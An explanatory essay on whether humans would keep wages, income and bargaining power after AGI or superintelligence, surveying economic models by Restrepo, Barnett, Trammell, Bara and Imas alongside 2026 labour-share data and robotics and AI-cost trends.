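# Will humans remain economically relevant after superintelligence?

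## What does it mean to be economically relevant after superintelligence?

Most adults have a place in the economy because somebody will pay for their work. Their wages support most households and provide much of governments' tax revenue, and they have some bargaining power because employers can't produce without them. If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do almost every job better and more cheaply than a person, people might still live well, and might even become much richer, but they would need another source of income and influence. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much income and influence people would keep. Some of this disagreement is about technology, but much of it arises because they use the word "relevance" to mean different things.

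Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. *Taking AGI Literally*, by the economist Tom Cunningham, uses the strongest reading of the term, a machine that can do every task any human can, including those that need obscure skills, with a robot for the physical ones. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence without good robots would fall short of AGI and would leave plumbers with work to do, though it would presumably be good at designing robots. AGI and superintelligence both run on computing resources, or compute. The price of compute largely determines what an hour of AI work costs, and so what an employer would pay a person for the same work.

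The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, includes wages and benefits in it but not profits, dividends, rents or interest. The human share is the fraction of all income or wealth that goes to humans, whether from work, ownership or transfers. It is close to 100% today because machines own nothing and all profits belong, directly or indirectly, to people. The labour share could therefore fall to zero without reducing the human share, provided that people owned all the machines.

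### Pay, property, transfers and bargaining power

Pay depends on a buyer who prefers a person's work to a machine's at a wage the person can live on. An owner, such as someone with shares in a chip maker, draws an income whether or not anybody wants her labour, as long as courts and governments keep enforcing her title. Transfers, such as pensions, benefits and charity, can reach people with neither a job nor property, and they last as long as the payer is willing or obliged to continue. Bargaining power is the ability to make others worse off by withholding something, as in a strike, a vote or a refusal to sell. It yields no income by itself, but people who have it tend to have safer pay, property and transfers.

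Wage work has supplied both income and bargaining power, but people can have one without the other. Oil states are the usual example. Autor and Kausik (2026) observe in *Resolving the automation paradox* that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, which typically have low labour shares, wide gaps in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a sovereign wealth fund for its citizens.

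### A smaller share of a larger economy

Human income is the human share multiplied by total output. Suppose that output stands at 100 and that humans receive 60% of it, AI systems having already come to hold the rest. Output then grows 100-fold, to 10,000, while the human share falls to 3%. Human income goes from 60 to 300:

$$\frac{0.03}{0.60} \times 100 = 5.$$

People's share has fallen by 95%, but they are five times richer. Output had to grow 20-fold for them to break even. If they had started from today's human share of nearly 100%, output would have had to grow about 33-fold for them to break even, and they would have ended up about three times richer. These figures assume a constant human population.

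Wages already show a mild version of the same effect. The average wage equals the labour share times output per hour of work, so automation that lowers the share can still raise the wage if it raises output enough. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their model assumes competitive markets, and they would expect wages to fall with the labour share if firms' market power had pushed it down. The finding also doesn't extend to a labour share near zero, because their proof shows that, for any given amount of capital per worker, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero.

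The five-fold gain can also be misleading, because the supply of some things does not grow with output. Cunningham expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually. If every buyer, human or AI, spends a fifth of its income on land, the price of land rises 100-fold along with total income. Humans with five times their old income can then afford one-twentieth of the land they used to occupy, and a household that wanted exactly its old mix of land and other goods would need almost 21 times its old income. Whether the household feels richer depends on how willing it is to accept more manufactured goods in place of land, and above all on whether it already owned its land. The supply of energy is less fixed than that of land, so its price could rise less.

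Rank is in fixed supply by definition. If a person's income grows five-fold while the largest fortunes grow a thousand-fold, that person has less influence at an auction or in a campaign for office. Average income can also rise five-fold even if most people have nothing and a few own a great deal.

### From Leontief's horses to transformative AI

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, compared workers to horses, and the comparison still frames the subject. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) noted that if productivity is measured in the usual way, by dividing each year's harvest by the falling number of farm horses, horses appear to become more productive as tractors replace them. In a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus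 (2015), he wrote that the claim that a displaced worker will necessarily find a job in some other industry was as invalid as the same claim about horses. Cutting wages could delay replacement, he argued, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the switch to tractors, but tractors keep improving and rations cannot shrink for ever.

Leontief thought people would avoid the horses' fate because they can reason and vote. He suggested that if horses could have voted, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture. He proposed shorter working hours and income transfers from outside the market, which people would use their bargaining power to secure once wages no longer supported them. He thought creative imagination was the one exception to the advance of machines.

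Later writers dropped the exception. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced a formal growth model in which machines could fully replace human labour. In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, such machines are at first too expensive to build, and wages rise in step with output per head. Once the machines are worth building, wages fall as fast as computer prices. With parameters Hanson considered conservative, world economic growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year. The economy would then grow a hundredfold in about ten years instead of more than a century.

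Human incomes could rise rapidly throughout if people kept a constant fraction of the capital. That condition is an assumption of the model, not a result, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* summarizes the outcome as wages for both humans and robots falling to subsistence while humans keep consuming well above it. Hanson also cited a median projection that the world economy would start doubling every year or two from around 2025, which has not happened.

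The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison with horses to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), which stressed that a technology can start as a complement to labour and end as a substitute for it. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful before cars and tractors made them redundant. Bostrom writes that the US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, in a passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?* According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, his forecast assumes cheap substitutes for people, rapid introduction, little regulation and strong property rights. Under those conditions, capital earns all the income, human owners become very wealthy, and everyone else relies on charity or redistribution. Bostrom's book also makes a bleaker comparison, mainly about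 control rather than income, with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Mainstream economists began to study the question seriously only recently. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a Stanford conference in September 2025 whose participants had to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and each work 10 to 100 times faster. The sixteen papers in the resulting volume disagree. In one, the labour share approaches zero; in another, physical experiments, regulators and slow human adoption hold back innovation. Cunningham is unsure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. Under his own strict definition, AGI has not arrived if there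 is still a bottleneck that only people can clear.

### The labour share in 2026

The labour share of the US nonfarm business sector was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low was 52.8% one quarter earlier, which the bureau reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share hovered around 63% for much of the post-war period, according to *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, and its sustained decline began in the early 2000s. On a broader measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

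Over the year to the third quarter, real hourly compensation rose 0.7% while output per hour rose 2.4%, so average pay grew but labour's share of output fell. Employers needed hardly any extra labour to raise output by 2.6%, as hours worked rose only 0.2%. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* calls it unusual for the share to fall during a period of low unemployment, when workers could once push for a larger one.

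How much of the decline is real is disputed. Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala estimates that about 40% of the 7.5-point fall since the 1990s comes from measurement (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*). After a 1986 tax reform, many business owners began reporting income as profit instead of wages. Software and computers wear out quickly, which inflates the gross output in the denominator. Official statistics also count pay in shares late, when it vests or when employees exercise it. Duggirala attributes the other 4.5 points to higher markups, automation and weaker bargaining power.

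Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, disputes the inference that the share of income workers lost went to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew 68%, while dividends and interest paid out grew only 52%; companies retained most of the growth in profits. Retained profits still belong to shareholders, though, which weakens this defence. Long also notes that rental income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, grew 92%, which she blames on a shortage of new housing. Those figures support her case that households have income besides wages, but they are also a present-day example of a scarce good becoming more expensive faster than pay rises.

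*AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken of Haver Analytics, gives a clear theoretical reason to expect AI to lower the labour share. The reason depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is exactly one, firms respond to cheaper machines by using proportionately more of them, and the split of income between capital and labour does not change. AI agents can replace certain workers almost perfectly, which pushes the elasticity above one, so falling AI prices shift income towards capital. Prakken looks for this effect but does not find it. He calculates labour's share of income excluding tariffs and similar taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. This share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022 and has not declined since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

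Economists interviewed by S&P Global (2026) call AI a leading contributor to the fall in labour's share since the pandemic and say that it lets firms delay hiring. But in Roytburg (2026), *'I don't think there's a floor'*, Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon says that the productivity gains behind record margins largely predate the AI boom, though he would not rule out a labour share below 50%. The New York Fed economists find that the post-pandemic fall resembles those of earlier business cycles and took place within industries.

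Most of the decline came before AI could do much office work, which supports the sceptics. It is harder to say what caused the rest. Grossman and Oberfield (2021) complain in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* that existing studies, taken together, explain the fall "many times over". International evidence does not settle the cause either. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, documents declines in other countries as well as the United States, but the average share across the eleven other rich countries studied by Autor and Kausik rose slightly between 1995 and 2021.

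Even a clear answer about 2026 would tell us little about an economy with AGI. The labour share does not measure who owns the machines or whether AI systems have begun to own wealth. And in Hanson's model, wages rise with output until machines become cheap enough to replace people, then fall, so a long record of rising wages is equally consistent with a later fall and with no fall at all. The history of horses poses the same problem. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet that promised farms would always keep some horses for light jobs. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and neither animal. Little more than a decade later, by Bostrom's figures, the number of horses was more than nine-tenths below its 1915 level.

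## Would people still earn wages if machines could do every job?

Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced on farms. Workers would be in the same position if AI could do their jobs for less than the cost of their food and rent. Economists disagree about whether that would happen, because machines that could do every job would also make the economy far more productive, which might make an hour of human work worth more.

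### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a full model of wages after AGI. In the model, either people or compute can do any kind of work. The total amount of work of type $\omega$ is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)},$$

where $L$ is hours of human labour, $Q$ is the compute that goes into the task, and $\alpha$ is the compute it takes to replace one hour of human work. If $\alpha$ is 50 for bookkeeping, then 100 units of compute do as much bookkeeping as a person does in two hours.

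Restrepo assumes that every $\alpha$ eventually becomes finite, which is his definition of AGI, and that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. AGI in this sense means that somebody knows how to turn compute into any kind of work, though doing so may still cost too much. For physical jobs, he counts the energy robots use as part of compute. He treats a therapist's human touch as a high $\alpha$, arguing that an AI therapist with enough compute could make up for whatever it lacks by always being available and never getting tired.

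He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the work's quantity and price both stay bounded. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and academic economics as examples.

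Compute eventually enters all bottleneck work. If people grew all the food and AI did everything else, expanding compute would increase the supply of everything except food. The price of food would rise until a unit of compute could earn more in farming than anywhere else, and its owners would then move some of it there. If pottery is supplementary work, its price may never rise high enough to attract any compute, and people would continue to make all of it.

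From then on, labour and compute add up instead of multiplying each other. A bookkeeper who works for an hour frees 50 units of compute for other uses, so her hour is worth exactly as much as 50 extra units of compute. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If all work is bottleneck work, output is therefore proportional to the whole pool of resources:

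$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\Big).$$

Here $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them in the task where they save the most compute, and $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, extra machines made workers more valuable because the machines needed operators. In this equation, extra compute raises output but leaves each worker's contribution at $A c_s$, which is also their wage in a competitive market. People in supplementary jobs that AI has not taken over earn less than $A c_s$, because at any higher wage employers would save money by automating them.

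The labour share then shrinks even though no one's pay falls. If human work is worth 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, labour earns half of all income. When machines supply 9,900, labour earns 1%. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations per second, its long-run limit at perhaps $10^{54}$, and the capacity of one human brain at $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$. On those figures, eight billion brains still have thousands to millions of times the capacity of all computers, and the labour share would collapse only as computers caught up. The comparison is rough, because the compute needed to replace a bookkeeper depends on the software and could be far less than a brain uses.

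More surprisingly, he proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. Suppose some workers cut themselves off in a "no-AGI zone" and produced things the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would produce exactly what they used to earn. If that were more than they earn now, moving them there would raise the economy's output, and a competitive economy would already have made every such move. Their present wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

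The proof covers only total wages, so a surgeon whose rare skill becomes cheap to copy can still lose a great deal. It also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. In practice, workers in a no-AGI zone would need land and energy, and they would have to outbid AI companies for both. Restrepo accepts this, but he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but a worker who owns no land might not benefit.

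Wages can even keep growing. When AI does science in Restrepo's model, better technology makes both labour and compute more productive. Output grows at $g(1 + 1/\beta)$ and wages grow at $g/\beta$, where $g$ is the growth rate of compute and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows 30% a year and $\beta$ is 2, wages grow 15% a year and output grows 45%, so labour's share of income still falls towards zero.

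The path there depends on whether compute or know-how is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks one by one as it becomes affordable, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move. If compute is plentiful but know-how is scarce, each breakthrough immediately automates a task. Workers whose tasks nobody can yet automate earn large premiums until a breakthrough automates the last of those tasks. Their wage then drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

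### Comparative advantage and the cost of another copy

Many economists expect people to keep finding paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything still gains by trading what it is least bad at. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If they trade one report for one meal, the person can cook for an hour and receive two reports instead of writing one. The AI's owner gets each meal for one report instead of five, so both gain and the person has a job.

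An AI system doesn't have to stop writing reports to cook, because its owner can start another copy. Ingredients aside, a meal then costs as much as running that copy for three minutes. If an hour of AI time costs $1, a meal costs five cents, and a person who cooks two meals an hour can earn at most ten cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, since writing reports would earn them only one cent an hour, but nobody can live on ten cents an hour. Employers might not hire even at that wage, because supervising a slow worker could easily cost more than ten cents an hour.

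This objection is right that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not any particular wage. But the wage need not be tiny, because copies are not free. Each one uses chips and electricity that could do something else. If AI time were scarce enough to rent for $500 an hour, the same cook could charge $50. That is the most the cook could earn in Restrepo's model, because an hour of the cook's work replaces a tenth of an hour of AI time. Restrepo also points out that the theory, devised by the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, doesn't require both sides to specialize, though it is commonly read that way. When one side is very large, it produces both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the small side trades.

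### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argues that wages could eventually fall below what a person needs to stay alive. He starts from a standard production function,

$$Y = A L^a K^b,$$

in which $A$ now stands for the level of technology, $L$ for labour and $K$ for capital such as factories and roads. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. If $a + b$ is less than one, the remainder reflects land and other resources that investment cannot increase. The wage is the output from one more unit of labour, $aAL^{a-1}K^b$.

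Take $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, and suppose that labour (humans plus AIs) and capital both grow 1,000-fold. The wage changes by a factor of

$$1000^{0.6-1} \times 1000^{0.3} = 1000^{-0.1} \approx 0.5.$$

The wage halves, although output grows about 500-fold. Technology would have to become twice as productive to keep the wage where it was. If humans did all the work at the start, their wages fall from 60% of total income to about 0.06%.

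Wages could fall much faster if AI multiplied before factories and infrastructure did. With 1,000 times the labour and no extra capital, the wage in this example drops by 94%. Barnett thinks this is plausible because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be very hard. Newer figures support him on the speed of AI's growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that nearly two billion agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

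But AI would also help build railways and do research, and Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after AGI. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and he doubts that anything like this is possible. Once technology stops improving, adding AI workers would only leave less land for each worker.

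Something similar happened before the Industrial Revolution, when growing populations pushed wages down until people could barely feed themselves. Hunger then limited the number of workers, which kept wages from falling further. With AGI, the number of workers can keep growing until wages cover only the energy an AI needs, which may be less than a person needs to survive. AI systems would also compete for farmland, so food could become more expensive while wages fell. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

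Fixed land alone does not explain the 20-year figure. With the exponents above and no technical progress, labour and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage by 90%. A crash by the 2040s is more likely if AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they use, or if fixed resources have a far greater weight than the one-tenth assumed in this example.

### Why more machines can raise wages

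The economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation could raise or lower wages. If a robot could do a day's skilled work with one kilowatt-hour of electricity, that electricity would produce valuable goods, and power plant owners could charge a high price for it. This weakens the common argument that nobody would pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Cheap robots in a single trade do lower wages in that trade, because its products become cheaper relative to everything else. But when robots enter every trade at once, this reason for wages to fall no longer applies, because the products of every trade can't all become cheaper relative to one another.

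The outcome depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines substitute for people. The table gives Trammell's results for an economy where capable machines are plentiful and the technology that makes human labour more productive has stopped improving.

| | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns to scale | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
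| Constant returns to scale | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Increasing returns to scale | Wages rise | Wages rise |

A simple version of one of his examples shows how wages can rise even though machines could produce everything alone. Suppose output is $(\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{L})^2$, where $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour, fixed at one unit. With one unit of capital, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so labour earns half of income. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. The wage has risen about 50-fold, while labour's share of income has fallen to about 1%.

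If robots are perfect substitutes for workers and returns to scale are constant, the wage settles at a fixed level. Trammell shows that this level depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot that can replace a worker. If robots need a lot of capital compared with the tools that humans and robots both use, much of the new wealth goes into tools, and wages rise. If robots need little, wages fall. Economic theory alone can't determine how much capital a robot will need, and Trammell warns against estimating it from a model fitted to today's economy, because the estimate depends on which parameter the modeller holds fixed.

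He also finds that economists in particular tend to assume, wrongly, that under constant returns extra capital can never hurt workers. The assumption fails because investors choose what kind of capital to build. If data centres and robots become productive enough on their own, investors move money out of the tools that workers use, and in one of his examples the wage falls towards zero while the economy grows. If those tools improve as fast as autonomous machines do, the wage rises instead. Automation may also lower almost everyone's pay while raising that of the few whose skills still complement machines.

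Barnett replied that he had set out almost exactly these conditions himself. He and Trammell differ mainly in emphasis. Trammell regards constant returns as a reasonable approximation near present conditions, because natural resources now receive only a small share of income. That is a good reason to doubt an early crash from scarce land, but it is weak evidence about an economy thousands of times larger, in which land could receive a much bigger share.

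### Two thresholds for the elasticity of substitution

An elasticity of substitution above one makes cheaper machines reduce the labour share, as Prakken argued in his analysis of recent US data. The elasticity has to be considerably higher before they reduce the wage. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives both thresholds from a model with physical capital, labour and AI. Write $\sigma$ for the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, $\theta$ for the share of income that goes to physical capital, and $s$ for AI's share of what labour and AI earn together. A 1% increase in AI then changes the wage by

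$$(1-\theta)\,s - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)s \quad \text{per cent}.$$

The first term is the productivity effect, in which more AI raises output per worker and therefore the demand for labour. The second is the displacement effect, which equals the percentage fall in the labour share and is positive whenever $\sigma$ exceeds 1. Displacement outweighs the productivity effect, and the wage falls, only when $\sigma$ exceeds $1/\theta$, which is about 3 because physical capital earns about a third of income. With Yango's central value of $\sigma = 2$, a 10% increase in AI raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by about 1%.

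Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest that Yango cites is about 1.3. He therefore considers a fall in wages empirically implausible. But these estimates come from machines that needed human operators. AI that can do every job is close to a perfect substitute for labour, and its elasticity could be far above 3. Until AI reaches that point, wages are likely to rise while labour's share of income falls.

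The wage threshold also depends on which other resources are fixed. Yango's calculation holds physical capital fixed, so added AI has to share the existing buildings and equipment. If investors expand physical capital in step with output and only land is fixed, the same algebra, with the exponents from the subsistence example, raises the threshold from 3 to 7. If no resources are fixed, there is no finite threshold, which is why wages rise in Trammell's table whenever returns are constant and machines are imperfect substitutes.

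### Would physical work protect the labour share?

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, tries to preserve the labour share by changing one assumption, so that no amount of compute can do some essential physical task. The change draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, often take far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. Output in this model is $X_c^{1-\beta}X_p^{\beta}$, where $X_c$ is cognitive work and $X_p$ is physical work. AI takes over the cognitive work and people do the physical work. The labour share settles at $\beta$ however much compute there is, so wages grow along with output.

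This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at one. If the two were harder to substitute for each other, physical workers would receive an ever larger share of income as compute grew. In either case, they keep a share only if machines can't do physical work with any amount of compute, or if the supply of compute reaches a limit before machines can take the work over. In Bara's numerical example, physical work requires ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, but still a finite amount. AI takes over cognitive work after about 11 years, at which point the labour share falls from 100% to 50%. It takes over physical work after about 92 years, and the labour share falls to zero.

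Those 92 years depend on compute growing by about 22% a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and if that rate could continue, the same example would take about 19 years. The example also has only half a million workers, and a workforce of 3.5 billion would add about nine years at that faster rate.

Recent robotics results count against the idea that machines cannot do ordinary physical work. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. A Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

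智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, compares the new model with an earlier one on individual tasks. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Since the new model can usually close the toolbox, that task plainly doesn't require infinite compute.

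The robots are still far from replacing most manual workers. If a job has ten steps and a robot completes each of them 96% of the time, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only about two times in three. The Mercedes trial was a proof of concept, and as 凤凰网 notes, Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. Without knowing the robots' speed and cost, outsiders cannot work out what wage they would undercut. The evidence for a long delay in automating some physical jobs is stronger than the evidence that those jobs are permanently protected. AI also still falls short in non-physical work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

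### How quickly could a wage ceiling fall?

Once AI can do a job, the cost of using it limits what an employer will pay a person. That cost has been falling quickly for tasks AI can already do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

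How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. The cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other estimates that vary even more, from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance.

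Suppose an AI system can do a job that pays $50 an hour, but costs $1,000 an hour to run. The worker is safe for now. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it drops below $50 after about 14 months and reaches $6 after two years. If it falls 4.7-fold a year, it drops below $50 after just under two years and reaches $5 after about three and a half. Even at the slower rate, the worker would have little time to retrain.

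Real jobs would probably not follow this curve so closely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full study behind these figures, measures the cost of reaching a given test score, but a business also has to pay for failed attempts, for checking and for somebody to take responsibility. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr, a co-author of Restrepo's, wrote that AI companies are running at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors. Costs can also fall only so far. In Restrepo's model, the compute that each task needs eventually settles at a minimum, and the ceiling then stops falling.

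A lower ceiling on wages doesn't reduce living standards by the same proportion, because as AI becomes cheaper, so do the things it produces. A wage of $6 might buy what $50 used to. A worker would lose little if she spent most of her pay on AI-made goods, but a great deal if she spent most of it on rent and food, unless AI also made housing and farming cheaper.

### What divides the optimists from the pessimists

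Most of these writers expect the labour share to fall towards zero once machines can do everything. Their disagreement about the wage itself comes down to a few assumptions:

- Whether some essential task stays beyond machines at any price. Only then does labour keep a fixed share of a growing economy, as in Bara's model.
- Whether compute stays expensive compared with the things people buy. A high price for AI time supports wages, and a low one drags them down in every job that AI can do.
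- Whether inventors and investors keep improving the tools that people use. In Trammell's examples, wages hold up if those tools improve nearly as fast as machines that work alone, and collapse if they don't.
- Whether land, energy and other resources hold back growth. Restrepo's proof that total wages rise requires that they do not, and Barnett's long-run argument requires that they do. Both could be right at different dates, with wages rising for decades while resources remain plentiful and falling once the economy has outgrown them.

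## Could demand for human-made goods and human company keep labour's share high?

Human-intrinsic goods are goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them. Concert-goers, for example, pay partly to hear people play. In most of the models above, a machine can replace a worker by doing the same task, but no amount of compute can supply a human-intrinsic good. The cost of compute therefore doesn't cap what a performer earns. If people want enough of these goods, labour could keep a large share of income even after machines can do everything else.

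### How a mild taste can dominate spending

Trammell gives a simple example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}),$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ the quantity of human-provided ones. The taste for human-provided goods is weak. They can never add more than 1 unit of satisfaction, while machine-made goods can add up to 10, and a consumer can live well without any human services at all.

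Machines can multiply, however, and people's working hours can't. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is $10e^{-K}$ for machine-made goods and $e^{-L}$ for human-provided ones. If $L$ stays at 1, spending shifts as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person ($K$) | Price of a machine-made unit relative to a human-provided one | Share of spending that goes to labour |
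|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles but their price falls by more than 99%, so total spending on them falls by more than 98%. Whenever there is a limit to the satisfaction that machine-made goods can bring, each doubling of their quantity past some point cuts their price by more than half, so total spending on them falls.

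Human-provided goods are also a luxury in this example. When $K$ is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of her budget on them.

Standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they treat everything the economy makes as a single "output" that can be either consumed or invested. In such a model, labour keeps its share only if people remain necessary for building robots and factories as well as for giving concerts. Few buyers care whether a person built the robot, so the labour share falls. Trammell suggests modelling consumption and investment goods separately, so that machines can build more machines without human help while consumers still want human performers. Machine-made goods then become plentiful faster, which pushes labour's share up sooner. Modellers also usually assume, for convenience,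 that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions, so their models can't show spending shifting towards luxuries as the economy grows.

### Imas on what stays scarce

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that real economies would move in this direction. He calls goods and services whose value depends partly on the person providing them the "relational sector". He expects spending and jobs to move there as AI makes everything else cheap, much as they once moved out of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. As food became cheaper, people ate more of it but spent a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on other things.

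Imas relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin and colleagues, who attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. If that pattern continues, what rich households buy today is a guide to what everyone will buy later. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

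He also has a psychological explanation for why this demand would keep growing. People want things partly because others want them and can't have them, and the desire to be ahead of others is hard to satisfy. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others would be barred from buying it.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI-made goods can carry the same kind of premium. Participants bid for physical art prints after reading descriptions that varied in how much AI was involved and how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel,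 he added that the bidders paid real money, that each saw only one version, and that the comparison was between one copy and 500. He also said that rarity made "no difference" to the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay.

Those percentages measure the value of rarity, so they don't directly give the price gap between human and AI work. Suppose each print were worth $10 as one of 500 copies. A sole copy would then sell for $14.40 if a human made it and $12.10 if an AI did. An artist who spent ten hours on the $14.40 print would earn less than $1.50 an hour. Such premiums could support a wage only if buyers became much richer and spent a good part of the gain on human work. Imas predicts this, but the experiment didn't test it.

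### Other experiments on the human premium

People usually favour human work when they are only asked for an opinion. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which participants liked the same paintings less, and rated them as less beautiful, profound and valuable, when they were labelled as AI-made. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) finds a similar effect for creative writing that persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

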